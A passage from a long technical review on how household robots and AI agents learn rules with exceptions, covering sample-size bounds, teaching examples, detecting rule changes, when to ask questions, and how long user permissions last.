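Zhang and colleagues also compared CRAFT with systems built on GPT-6.1 Sol. A simulated humanoid robot had to choose the right item from three or four on a table and push it. One rival agent had a memory of past examples and a page of rule notes that it could edit. The others were adaptations of DROC and CarryOn. Each system did 120 scored jobs in six runs, and in three of the runs the rule changed without notice. A *wrong dispatch* is an order to push an unacceptable item, whether or not the push succeeds.

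| System | Jobs accepted | Wrong dispatches | Wrong dispatches in runs with a rule change | Questions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 96 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent with memory and notes | 94 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| CRAFT, on new scenes | 96 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| CarryOn adaptation, on the same new scenes | 90 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 9 |

CRAFT completed slightly more jobs and asked fewer questions than the agent with notes or the CarryOn adaptation, but it gave more wrong orders. The other two lost some jobs when they exceeded a 60-second limit, which CRAFT never did. These timeouts don't fully explain their lower error counts, because about 8% of the orders they gave were wrong, compared with 10% or 11% for CRAFT.

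Nearly all of CRAFT's errors came in runs where the rule changed. In the 30 jobs after a change, it completed 21 and the agent with notes completed 23. On the new scenes, CRAFT completed 17 and the CarryOn adaptation 22. The DROC adaptation, which could add lessons but not delete them, completed only 19. This fits the idea that editable notes help with changed rules, but with six runs per system, a difference of a few jobs could be due to chance. In the first comparison, six of CRAFT's 13 wrong orders came from a single run whose rules weren't on its list.

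One run used a fixed rule much like a norm with an exception. A white marker on the table determined whether the leftmost or the rightmost item was correct. CRAFT and the agent with notes both completed 16 of 20 jobs without a wrong order. On the new scenes, CRAFT completed 18 jobs with one wrong order, and the CarryOn adaptation completed 13 with three wrong orders. So these systems can learn a simple exception from yes/no verdicts, at least when the marker is plainly visible and the feedback is always correct.

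DROC and CarryOn were built to work with what people say, but in this comparison they received only verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DROC adaptation after the other two systems, on scenes they had already used. The results show how well language models generalise from verdicts alone, which is harder than generalising from a verdict with a reason, such as "yes, because it's dirty".

Model size also matters. In an earlier test, a language model with 8 billion parameters wrote candidate rules as short programs. Most of its rules were too narrow, a fault Wu and colleagues had also found in TidyBot's summaries, and the model scored 0.235 lower on new scenes than a version of CRAFT without the gate. A frontier model did better in a small trial of six runs. With rules that CRAFT's list couldn't express, it beat CRAFT's method in two runs and tied in one.

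Zhang and colleagues had the small language model propose rules and let CRAFT weigh them against the verdicts. The score on new scenes fell by 0.039, although the uncertainty range just included no change. They haven't yet tried this with a frontier model.

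## How many examples are needed?

A robot that can ask questions needs only two to find out which of the four readings of "go ahead" Mira meant. It first asks about the clean teapot. If she says no, the exception covers either this mug or her dirty dishes, and the robot asks about a dirty plate to find out which. If she says yes, the exception covers either her kitchenware or all her things, and the robot asks about the sketchbook. A robot that only watches might wait months before anyone moves the teapot.

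The number of examples needed depends on who picks them, how many rules the learner considers, and how often the exception comes up.

### Random examples and ideal questions

An ideal yes/no question halves the list of candidates, so narrowing |H| candidates to one takes log₂|H| questions, rounded up. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, compares this to the game of 20 questions and notes that it takes more questions when none splits the list evenly.

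Random examples teach less, because most of them fit nearly every candidate. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, shows how many are enough. Take a rule that gives the wrong verdict in more than a share ε of situations. The chance that it fits one random example is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it fits m independent ones is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With |H| candidates, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below δ, the learner needs

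$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any rule that fits all m examples will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of situations. The table uses ε = 0.1 (10% error) and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence).

| What the learner considers | Candidates | Random examples | Ideal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four readings of "go ahead" | 4 | 44 | 2 |
| A list as long as CRAFT's | 1,800 | 105 | 11 |
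| Conjunctions over ten yes/no features | 59,049 | 140 | 16 |
| Any set of combinations of those features | 2^1,024 | 7,128 | 1,024 |

A conjunction is an exception such as "dirty and a dish". Each of the ten features must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible conjunctions. This list is over 30 times as long as CRAFT's, but learning an exception from it takes only a third more random examples, because doubling a list adds just seven examples or one question.

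In the last row, the learner assumes nothing about the form of an exception. Ten features allow 1,024 combinations, and the robot can't infer the verdict on one from the verdicts on others, so it has to ask about all of them. The textbook gives a larger case, with 30 features, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%. Learning a conjunction then takes about 752 examples, while learning an unrestricted rule takes almost 15 billion.

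These figures assume that every verdict is correct and that the right rule is on the list. If 5% of Mira's answers were misleading, each answer would carry about 71% as much information as a reliable one, and 1,800 candidates would take roughly 15 questions instead of 11. If no candidate is exactly right, the formula in the slides has 2ε² in place of ε. The robot then needs 525 random examples to be 95% sure that its rule does at most ten percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. This case is closer to that of Zhang and colleagues' robot, since they removed the right family of rules from its list.

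Mira may care more about how many mistakes she has to correct. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining candidates rules out at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes with 1,800 candidates and 15 with 59,049, whatever order the cases come in. This limit holds only if Mira corrects every mistake, including the times the learner left a dish that she would have let it take.

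### Waiting for a rare exception

The bound limits average error, and a rare exception barely affects the average. If Mira's exception for dirty dishes matters in 1% of the situations the robot meets, the plain rule "do not move Mira's things" is right in the other 99% and easily meets a standard of 10% error. After 105 random examples, there is still a 35% chance that none involved the exception, in which case the plain rule fits everything the robot has seen.

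Lowering the allowed error from 10% to 1% raises the bound for 1,800 candidates to about 1,050 examples. The main difficulty is encountering the exception at all. If the exception arises with probability p in each observation, the chance of missing it N times in a row is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, it takes 299 observations to bring this chance below 5%.

One sighting may not be enough either. For the suspicious robot described earlier, one "go ahead" raised its belief in the exception only from 1% to 16%. A second would raise it to 78%, and a third to 99%. The table shows how many random observations the robot needs for a 95% chance of at least one sighting, and for a 95% chance of at least three.

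| How often the exception arises | One sighting | Three sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of situations | 29 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,294 |

At one relevant situation an evening, 299 observations take almost ten months and 2,995 take more than eight years.

Rarity matters much more than the number of exceptions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a similar calculation for demonstrations. If an expert sometimes visits |S| different situations, and the rarest turns up in a demonstration with probability p, the chance that N demonstrations miss at least one is at most

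$$|S|(1-p)^N$$

If 20 exceptions each arise 1% of the time, 597 demonstrations reduce the chance of missing at least one of them to 5%. Reaching the same 5% chance for a single exception takes about half as many demonstrations, so covering all 20 only about doubles the number needed.

These waiting times apply to a robot that watches other people. A robot that learns only from verdicts on its own actions may wait forever, because it gets no verdict on the dishes it leaves alone.

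### What a helpful teacher can do

Mira knows which cases are informative, so she can choose them. The most useful are *contrasting pairs*, two cases that differ in one respect and get opposite verdicts. Four examples are enough to single out "dirty and a dish" among all 59,049 conjunctions:

| Example | Verdict | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| A dirty mug | Yes | The exception covers at least this case |
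| A dirty dish that differs from the mug in the other eight features | Yes | Those eight features don't matter |
| A case like the mug, but clean | No | The object must be dirty |
| A case like the mug, but not a dish | No | The object must be a dish |

Other conjunctions may need more examples, but never more than 11, which is one more than the number of features. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) credits Goldman and Kearns with the general measure, the *teaching dimension*. This is the smallest number of labelled examples that is enough to teach any rule on the list to any learner that chooses a rule consistent with the examples.

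Such a learner needs refusals too, because permissions alone never rule out "all her things". If the learner instead picks the narrowest exception that fits, the first two examples are enough, provided the second dish differs from the mug in every irrelevant way. If both are on her desk, the robot will conclude that the exception holds only there.

Teaching that there is no exception can take surprisingly many examples. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) considers a rule that covers either exactly one of m items or none. To teach "none", a teacher has to rule out all m items, because any item left out could still be covered. Mira would have to refuse each of her 48 things. The paper also discusses learners that prefer some hypotheses to others. If the robot assumes there is no exception until it sees one, Mira doesn't have to say anything.

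Mira can also skip the examples and say "you can take my dirty dishes". Tan and colleagues' ownership learner could adopt a stated rule after one instruction.

These counts don't carry over to neural networks. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classic teaching dimension describes a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples, usually from a finite or countable list. Most modern learners adjust numerical parameters until they reach a single solution, and four well-chosen examples may not be enough for them to reach the right one.

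### Knowing when to stop

Mira can't see what the robot has understood, so she doesn't know when she has shown it enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot decide. Their robot keeps a posterior over the rewards its teacher might have in mind, draws many samples from it and calculates how badly its current plan would do under each. The measure is

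$$\text{regret} = \frac{V^* - V_{\text{robot}}}{V^* - V_{\text{random}}}$$

where V* is the expected total reward of the best possible plan, V_robot that of the robot's plan and V_random that of acting at random. A regret of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than chance. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when it estimates, with a margin for sampling error, that there is at least a 95% chance that its regret is below a limit the user has set.

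In a 5-by-5 grid with four features, the estimated worst-case regret fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each a single correct move from one cell. Two older guarantees based on general inequalities would require 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to keep regret below 10% in similar grids.

Trinh and colleagues also tested the method with 11 people. With a regret limit of 30%, the participants had to demonstrate the right move in 22% of the situations in a grid world and 25% in a driving game. This was over 60% fewer situations than in simulations that picked them at random, even though some of the participants' moves were wrong. The researchers suspect that people chose more informative situations. When the robot chose the situations itself in simulation, it needed about 13% fewer than with random choice. People may therefore be good at picking examples even without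 training, but this compares a small study with a simulation.

For exceptions, the stopping rule has the same weakness as the random-example bound, because regret is also an average over the situations in which the robot might start. If dirty dishes are rare and leaving one on the desk does little harm, the robot could stop without having learned the exception. The version in which the robot chooses what to ask about is more promising. It picks the situation where its plan might lose the most, so it could ask about a dirty dish without waiting for one to turn up. But it has to know that dirtiness might matter, since the method assumes that the robot and the teacher use the same features.

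A simpler rule is to stop when the robot's plan hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. Trinh and colleagues found that robots using this rule were much worse at judging whether they had learned enough. If an exception arises 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that five random demonstrations in a row will not include it.

### How much data constraint learners need

The guarantees for constraint inference are less concrete. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that explores an unfamiliar environment. At each step it records what its action led to and what the expert would have done there. Their basic algorithm, BEAR, needs a number of samples n of at most

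$$n \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, ε the error allowed and γ the weight on later rewards. The Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula shows how fast the number of examples needed grows but doesn't give a count. Halving the allowed error quadruples this bound but only doubles the earlier one.

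Adding ten yes/no facts about the context multiplies the number of situations, and so the formula's bound, by 1,024. A learner that looks for a conjunction of those facts avoids most of this increase, because it assumes that a few of them explain the exception.

The factor σ gets larger when breaking the rule would gain the expert little. Jonas would save only one step by cutting through Mira's bedroom, so his staying out is weak evidence of a ban. If the shortcut saved him ten steps, the robot would infer the ban much sooner. Yue and colleagues' second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with plans that might be the best. In simulated grid worlds, it needed fewer samples than five other strategies. Yue and colleagues leave open the minimum number of samples that any algorithm would need.

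Recent robot studies report using few demonstrations. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers its partner's constraints from earlier joint work. In tests with two mobile robot arms, the share of constraints it got wrong fell from 19% after one demonstration to 0.9% after eight. These counts exclude the data used to train the inference model. With two arms on fixed bases, observing both partners instead of only the constrained one roughly halved the error.

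*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the problem that existing methods can require many demonstrations. Its algorithm samples several versions of the unknown constraint that fit the data so far, and uses them to generate informative demonstrations. This is the same idea as asking about the teapot, applied to continuous movements. Neither study was about exceptions, though, so eight demonstrations may be enough for a fixed limit but not for a rule with exceptions.

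### When two contexts always occur together

Some questions remain open however much data the robot collects. Suppose Mira never leaves a meal half eaten and washes up as soon as she can. Every dirty dish on her desk is then one she has finished with, and every clean dish is one she is about to use. The exceptions "dirty" and "finished with" predict the same verdict every evening, so the odds between them never change from the robot's prior odds.

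The random-example bound still holds in this case, because both rules are right about every situation the robot meets. The bound requires future situations to come from the same source as the examples. That condition fails when a visitor leaves a half-drunk coffee on the desk, and a robot that had chosen "dirty" would pour the coffee away. Asking one question about a half-full cup would have shown the robot which rule was right, even if it had never seen such a cup on the desk.

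Demonstrations have the same problem, which is why Liu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed. A common remedy is to choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. That gives the learner a single answer but no new evidence, and it can leave out real rules. In two of Yue and colleagues' grid worlds, the learner never found some forbidden cells because they didn't affect the expert's best route.

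A learner can also infer too much. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, even a perfect learner marks as forbidden both the situations that really are forbidden and every situation from which the expert could no longer avoid them. If Jonas is pushing a heavy trolley that he can't stop quickly, he will never steer it towards Mira's easel at close range. A robot watching him would treat the floor around the easel as forbidden too. That makes sense if the robot is pushing the same trolley, but it is too cautious if the robot can stop at once.

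### Learning exceptions by trial and error

The counts are far higher for a robot that starts with no concepts. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cube". Each robot had two wheels, an arm and a very coarse camera. It earned rewards for carrying out commands and for exploring things it couldn't yet predict. In the main experiment, the robots trained on only 60 of the 180 commands that could be formed from six verbs, six colours and five shapes. They succeeded 85% of the time on the commands they had never practised.

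The researchers then added two exceptions by swapping the meanings of "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole". To succeed at either command, a robot had to do what the other one said. After 60,000 rounds of training, the average success rates of ten robots were:

| Type of command | Success |
|---|---|
| Practised | 83% |
| Not practised | 74% |
| Swapped | 51% |

Individual robots varied widely around the average for swapped commands, from 5% to 90% success. Success on unpractised commands was also 11 points lower than in the main experiment. Learning the exceptions may have weakened the general rule, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

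Nine of the ten robots had U-shaped learning curves on the exceptions. They succeeded at first, then got worse, and finally did better than before. Without the swaps, all ten improved steadily on the same commands. The researchers examined one robot more closely. Halfway through training, its internal representation of "watch magenta pillar" was grouped with the other "watch" commands, as if the robot were applying the general rule. By the end, it was close to the "be near" commands. Children go through something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

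An early success is therefore weak evidence that a learner of this kind has mastered an exception. If Mira checked once that the robot took her dirty mug and never checked again, she could miss the period when it applied her general rule to everything. However, the swaps were arbitrary, whereas dirt gives the robot a reason to treat the mug differently from the sketchbook. The robots also had to learn to see, move and understand words at the same time, so 60,000 rounds is a poor guide to how many a robot that can already do all three would need.

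### The counts side by side

The systems in this table had different tasks and different kinds of evidence, so the counts give only a sense of scale.

| Learner | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TidyBot | Two examples for each place | 91.2% of new objects in the right place |
| Tan and colleagues' ownership learner | Verdicts on half of 20 blocks | 94.5% of verdicts right, with known owners |
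| Zhang and colleagues' CRAFT | 4 fully judged jobs, then at most one verdict on each of 36 | 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs in new scenes |
| Claude Opus 5 in Li and colleagues' NormGym | 200 steps | 55.3% of tasks done without a violation |
| A reinforcement learner in NormGym | 1 million steps for each norm | 12.7% at best |
| Tinker and colleagues' robots | 60,000 rounds of training | 51% success on two exceptions |

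The learners that needed the fewest examples already had a short list of possible rules or, like TidyBot, a language model's general knowledge. The reinforcement learner in NormGym had neither and did worst, with 5,000 times as many steps as Claude Opus 5. It rarely finished a task without breaking the norm, even in the layouts where it had trained, and its success rate fell to 2% in new layouts.

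More evidence doesn't always help the stronger models either. In NormGym, their guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off well short of perfect, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised throughout the remaining 150 steps.

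## How can a robot tell an exception from a mistake or a changed rule?

A robot that collects examples also has to work out whether each one shows a mistake, an exception or a changed rule. Suppose it sees Jonas carry a dirty bowl from Mira's desk to the kitchen. He may have made a mistake, because he forgot her rule or mistook the bowl for his own. Mira may have made an exception for dirty dishes. Or she may have dropped the rule last week without telling the robot.

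Suppose the robot starts with a 70% probability that the rule stands without exceptions, 20% that it has an exception for dishes, and 10% that it has lapsed. Jonas would take the bowl 5% of the time under the first explanation and 80% of the time under either of the others. A few days later, he also takes Mira's sketchbook. An exception for dishes doesn't cover that, so he would take it 5% of the time under the first two explanations and 80% of the time if the rule has lapsed.

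| Explanation | At the start | After the bowl | After the sketchbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 70% | 13% | 2% |
| An exception for dirty dishes | 20% | 58% | 11% |
| A lapsed rule | 10% | 29% | 87% |

If Jonas had taken a second dirty bowl instead, the chance that the first was a slip would have dropped to 1%, but the exception would still have been twice as likely as a lapsed rule, as it was at the start. He would take dirty dishes under either explanation, so watching him take more of them can't show the robot which is right. The robot needs to see what he does with other things. If the sketchbook had been in his way and he had left it there, the chance of a lapsed rule would have fallen from 29% to 8%, because he would leave it 20% of the time under a lapsed rule and 95% of the time otherwise.

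The 87% depends on the robot considering only a few explanations. Mira might allow Jonas both to borrow the sketchbook and to clear her dishes. If the robot had started with a 2% belief in this pair of exceptions, the pair would now be a fifth as likely as a lapsed rule, because the two explanations predict both events equally well. Seeing what happens to a third kind of object, such as her headphones, would help the robot tell these two explanations apart.

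Jonas's earlier behaviour matters too. If he left dirty dishes alone on ten evenings last month, an exception almost certainly didn't exist then, because someone who takes them 80% of the time would leave them ten times in a row only once in ten million tries. Any exception must therefore be new, so the robot has to consider that something changed even if it explains his behaviour as an exception.

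### Noticing that a rule has changed

A surprising event can justify learning a lot or almost nothing. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* describes an experiment in which people placed a shield to block cannonballs. In one condition, an extreme shot meant the cannon's aim had changed, and participants moved the shield a long way. In the other, extreme shots were one-offs, and they left it where it was.

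A learner can weigh these two possibilities by estimating how long ago the last change happened. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) calls this time the *run length*. With each new observation, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, and the algorithm keeps a probability for every possible length.

Suppose Mira has refused 20 times to let the robot move her sketchbook, and there is a 1% chance that she changes her rule before each verdict. A learner that began with no opinion now expects a "yes" about once in 22 verdicts under the old rule and half the time under a new one. If Mira then says yes, the probability that her rule has changed rises to 10%. A second yes raises it to 48%, and a third to 85%. If the chance of a rule change before each verdict were 10%, the first yes would already raise the probability to 55%. The robot therefore needs some idea of how often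 Mira changes her rules before it can interpret an unexpected verdict.

*Forgetting* is a simpler method that doesn't try to detect when a rule changed. CRAFT, for example, pulls its weights 0.2% of the way back towards their starting values. Suppose its 1,800 rules start equally likely, and 20 verdicts in a row contradict one of them. Each verdict divides that rule's odds by 19, so without forgetting, the rule would need 20 favourable verdicts to recover. With forgetting, its weight is never below about one in 900,000 when a new verdict arrives, so it needs only five to overtake the leading rule. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that their robots adapted poorly to unannounced changes.

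In other systems, old memories lose influence with age. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, gave a smart-home assistant a memory of confirmed and corrected choices. When a user makes a request, the assistant finds similar past requests and gives each one the weight

$$w_i = S_i^{3}\,e^{-0.1\,t_i}$$

where $S_i$ is its similarity to the new request and $t_i$ its age in days. A memory's weight halves in about a week. The assistant then predicts the user's choice from the weighted average of the past ones.

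The researchers tested it on 30 simulated sequences of eight requests. The comparison system retrieved similar past preferences and gave them to the language model as text.

| What the user did | What counts as success | AdaHome | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the same preference | Repeating it | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Deviated briefly, then went back | Returning to the old preference | 80% | 10% |
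| Changed for good | Adopting the new preference | 100% | 30% |

AdaHome took an average of 2.6 requests to adopt a new preference, slightly more than the retrieval system's 2.0. AdaHome was much better at telling a brief deviation from a lasting change, but neither is an exception. For example, if Mira always wants dim lights when she has a headache, AdaHome can learn this only if she words those requests differently from her others.

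A permission also doesn't expire as memories fade. Until something new arrives, all the relevant memories lose weight at the same rate, so their average stays the same. If Mira said yes once in January and nobody has mentioned it since, the assistant will be just as sure in December that it has permission.

Some changes may be harder to notice than others. In *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021), people played a game with computer-controlled players whose behaviour followed a norm that later changed. Participants adapted in every case but one, which involved a norm of actively harming others. They also learned active behaviours faster than omissions. A robot watching Jonas could have a similar problem, because it can see him carry off dishes when Mira starts to allow it, but when she stops allowing it, he just leaves them where they are.

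### When the latest statement wins

If Mira says what she wants, the robot doesn't have to infer a change from her verdicts. The calculus that Olson and colleagues developed records when a person said something and lets later statements defeat conclusions from earlier ones. A ban extends to more specific acts, so "don't move my things" also covers her dishes. The effect of a later statement depends on which of the two is more general:

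| Mira says first | Mira says later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't move my things | You may take my dirty dishes | The ban has an exception for dirty dishes |
| You may take my dirty dishes | Don't move my things | The ban covers her dishes too |
| Don't move my sketchbook | You may move my things | The sketchbook is still off limits |
| You may move my things | Don't move my sketchbook | The sketchbook is off limits |

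Many systems resolve such conflicts by following the most specific norm. That gives the same results in every row except the second, where it would keep the exception for dishes. Olson and colleagues call this strategy a red herring. They argue that the specific norm prevails in the last two rows because there is no conflict. In their logic, permission for a general kind of act doesn't extend to every specific version of it, so "you may move my things" doesn't by itself permit moving the sketchbook. When two norms do conflict, the later one takes precedence.

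The calculus is also most likely to produce the wrong interpretation of Mira's statement in the second row. She may have said "don't move my things" as a reminder, expecting the robot to remember the exception for dishes. Olson and colleagues treat each statement as a direct expression of the speaker's beliefs and leave ambiguity and unreliable speakers to future work.

Mira's wording can help. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to detect changed preferences. The model's instructions list phrases such as "but now" and "no longer" as signs of a change, and classify "I like X when tired" as a conditional preference, which adds information without replacing anything. "Go ahead" contains neither kind of clue, so the robot may have to ask Mira what she means.

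### Acting, holding off or asking

After seeing Jonas take the bowl, the robot is 87% sure that dirty dishes may go to the kitchen, whether through an exception or because the rule has lapsed. Whether it should take the next one depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose wrongly moving something costs 20 points, needlessly leaving it costs 1, and asking costs 0.5 but settles the matter. If p is the probability that the robot may move the object, the expected costs are

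$$\text{act: } 20(1-p) \qquad \text{hold off: } p \qquad \text{ask: } 0.5$$

To minimize expected loss, the robot should act when p is above 0.975, hold off when p is below 0.5, and ask when p is in between. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever p is above 20/21, or about 0.952, so the option to ask raises the threshold for acting.

The two sightings of Jonas therefore lead to different decisions. The robot may move Mira's headphones only if the whole rule has lapsed.

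| Object | After the bowl | After the sketchbook |
|---|---|---|
| Another dirty dish | 87%: ask | 97.6%: act |
| Mira's headphones | 29%: hold off | 87%: ask |

CRAFT's asking range of 25% to 75% would be a poor fit here. At 87%, the robot would take the dirty dish without asking and lose 2.5 points on average, five times the penalty for asking a question.

A question is worth more if the robot can reuse the answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) examines whether a person's intervention is a one-time rescue or a reusable correction. If Mira's answer about the headphones also covers the next nine evenings, holding off on all ten evenings has an expected loss of 10p. Asking then has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 5%, so the robot should ask even when p is 29%.

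### Choosing what to ask

A robot with several open questions could ask the one whose answer would reduce its uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is zero when the robot is sure of one explanation and highest when all are equally likely. A question's *information gain* is how much its answer would lower the entropy on average.

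Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, used this measure for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot first sees two demonstrations, and a language model proposes five preferences that would explain them. The model also writes two yes/no questions for each pair of preferences, 20 in all. It plays the part of a user with each preference to predict how that user would answer. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain, updates the probability of each preference by Bayes' rule, and repeats. It stops when it has a plan that does almost as well as the best available plan under every preference that is still plausible.

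The researchers tested this on 100 cases with simulated users. The last column gives the share of cases in which the plan based on the inferred preference was also perfect under the true preference.

| Method | Questions per case | Preference right |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 35% |
| Language model manages the whole conversation | About 7.7 | 39% |
| Language model chooses among listed preferences | 4 | 43% |
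| APRICOT | 2.15 | 58% |

APRICOT did best with the fewest questions, but it still failed in 42% of cases. It assumes that one of its five candidates is equivalent to the true preference, and no question can reveal a preference that isn't on the list. It used GPT-4, so a current language model might propose better candidates.

The most informative question also may not be the most useful. After Jonas takes the bowl, asking Mira about her headphones has an information gain of 0.87 bits, because her answer would show whether the rule has lapsed. Asking about a dirty plate gains only 0.55 bits. But if the plate is the only thing the robot has to deal with that evening, it should ask about the plate. APRICOT partly avoids this problem because it stops asking once it has a good enough plan, even if it doesn't know which preference is right.

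### Do people mind, and do they answer consistently?

Answering a robot's questions takes some attention, and several researchers have tried to quantify this. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.8, the same as one that is always right but asks a question every fourth step. But this measure counts every mistake equally, so losing a sketchbook lowers the score no more than leaving a mug on the desk.

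The timing of questions also matters. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks only when its entropy exceeds a threshold that represents the burden of interrupting. The threshold is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to ask several questions in a row. In *EgoAsk*, 18 people taught a robot about household objects while tidying. Eleven preferred answering the robot's questions during the task to the two other methods they tried. Some participants found these questions disruptive, and some would rather have answered after they had finished. Participants found it easier to keep track of what the robot still needed to know when it asked questions than when they decided for themselves what to teach.

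Clarifying questions may even improve how people feel about a system. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), users who answered a language model's clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, although their trust in it did not differ significantly. None of these studies tested asking the same person questions every day for years, as a household robot might.

The larger problem may be that people answer the same question inconsistently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers repeated six of the choices across several sessions and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026),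 ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is the agreement one would expect if each answer had an independent 20% chance of differing from the person's usual view. Agreement was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones.

Answers this unreliable can make a question pointless. In the case of the dirty dish at 87%, suppose a share e of Mira's answers is misleading and the robot follows whatever she says. The expected cost of asking is then

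$$0.5 + e\,[\,p + 20(1-p)\,]$$

At e = 5%, this comes to 0.67, which is better than the 0.87 for holding off. At 20% it is 1.18, so the robot should hold off without asking. Asking and holding off are equal at about 11%. Mira probably answers questions about her own dishes more consistently than strangers answer questions about kidneys. But the robot is most likely to need help with harder cases, where people's answers vary more.

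Some inconsistent answers don't reflect any settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to identical chatbot responses. It classified 57% as *non-attitudes*, where nothing in the content gave people a basis for a stable preference, and 32% as *constructed preferences*, where people could reasonably judge the content in conflicting ways. Only one case involved a genuine preference that was still forming. If the robot asks Mira whether it may move her old bus tickets, she may say whatever comes to mind. A different answer next week would then be weak evidence that her rule has changed.

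Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a person's answers changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. A learner should ignore changes caused by tiredness but follow those that reflect what the person has worked out. When Mira contradicts herself, the robot may therefore learn more by asking for her reason than by asking for another yes or no.

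### Permissions that run out

Mira's permission may also have applied only that evening, in which case the ban would apply again the next day. If she then refused, a robot that had stored her "go ahead" as permanent would wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind.

Designers of software agents face the same problem when users give the agents access to files or accounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a permission can go stale before its time limit, for example because the task is finished or the object has become more sensitive. If Mira lets the robot move her papers until ten o'clock so that it can wipe the desk, the permission should end when the desk is clean, even if that is at nine. The paper's remedies include events that automatically cancel a permission and limits on how many times it can be used.

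Another remedy is to check with the user again, but users who are asked too often get tired and give broad approvals, telling the system to remember the answer. If the robot asks Mira about every mug, she may end up saying "take whatever you like", and the robot would lose the rule.

A robot can also try to infer from the conversation how long a permission lasts, as CarryOn's planner does. Wang and colleagues have a second program reread the dialogue after each plan ends to find lasting preferences that the planner missed, but this program could also mistake a temporary permission for a lasting one. To avoid guessing, the robot could ask whether the permission is just for tonight or from now on.

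Users also need a way to take a permission back. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

Someone may withdraw a permission because they have lost confidence in the robot, even though the norm hasn't changed. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. Similarly, if the robot chips a plate and Mira then tells it to leave her dishes alone, she may still be happy for Jonas to clear them.

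### Who may grant an exception?

Suppose Jonas tells the robot, "Take Mira's mug, she won't mind." He can't waive her rule, but he may know what she wants. If the robot was 50% sure that Mira wouldn't mind, and Jonas is right about her four times out of five, it should now be 80% sure. With the costs above, it should still ask her.

Other rules belong to the whole household. *LUDIUS* distinguishes personal preferences from house rules, which apply to everyone who meets their conditions. Mira can make an exception to "do not move Mira's things", but she probably can't decide alone that the robot may vacuum at midnight. The robot therefore needs to record who can change each rule. Olson and colleagues mention giving priority to the highest authority as a third common strategy for resolving conflicts, but they leave combining different people's norms to future work.

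If a robot doesn't record who said what, it can mistake disagreement between users for a changing rule. Suppose Mira wants her paintings left on the kitchen table overnight, while Jonas wants the table clear for breakfast. A robot that pools their answers about whether to clear the table would get "no" and "yes" in turn, and might infer that the rule keeps changing or that its users are unreliable.

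Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, let a robot weigh such conflicts as arguments. Each argument has a starting strength τ between 0 and 1, and other arguments can support or attack it. If E is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, its final strength is

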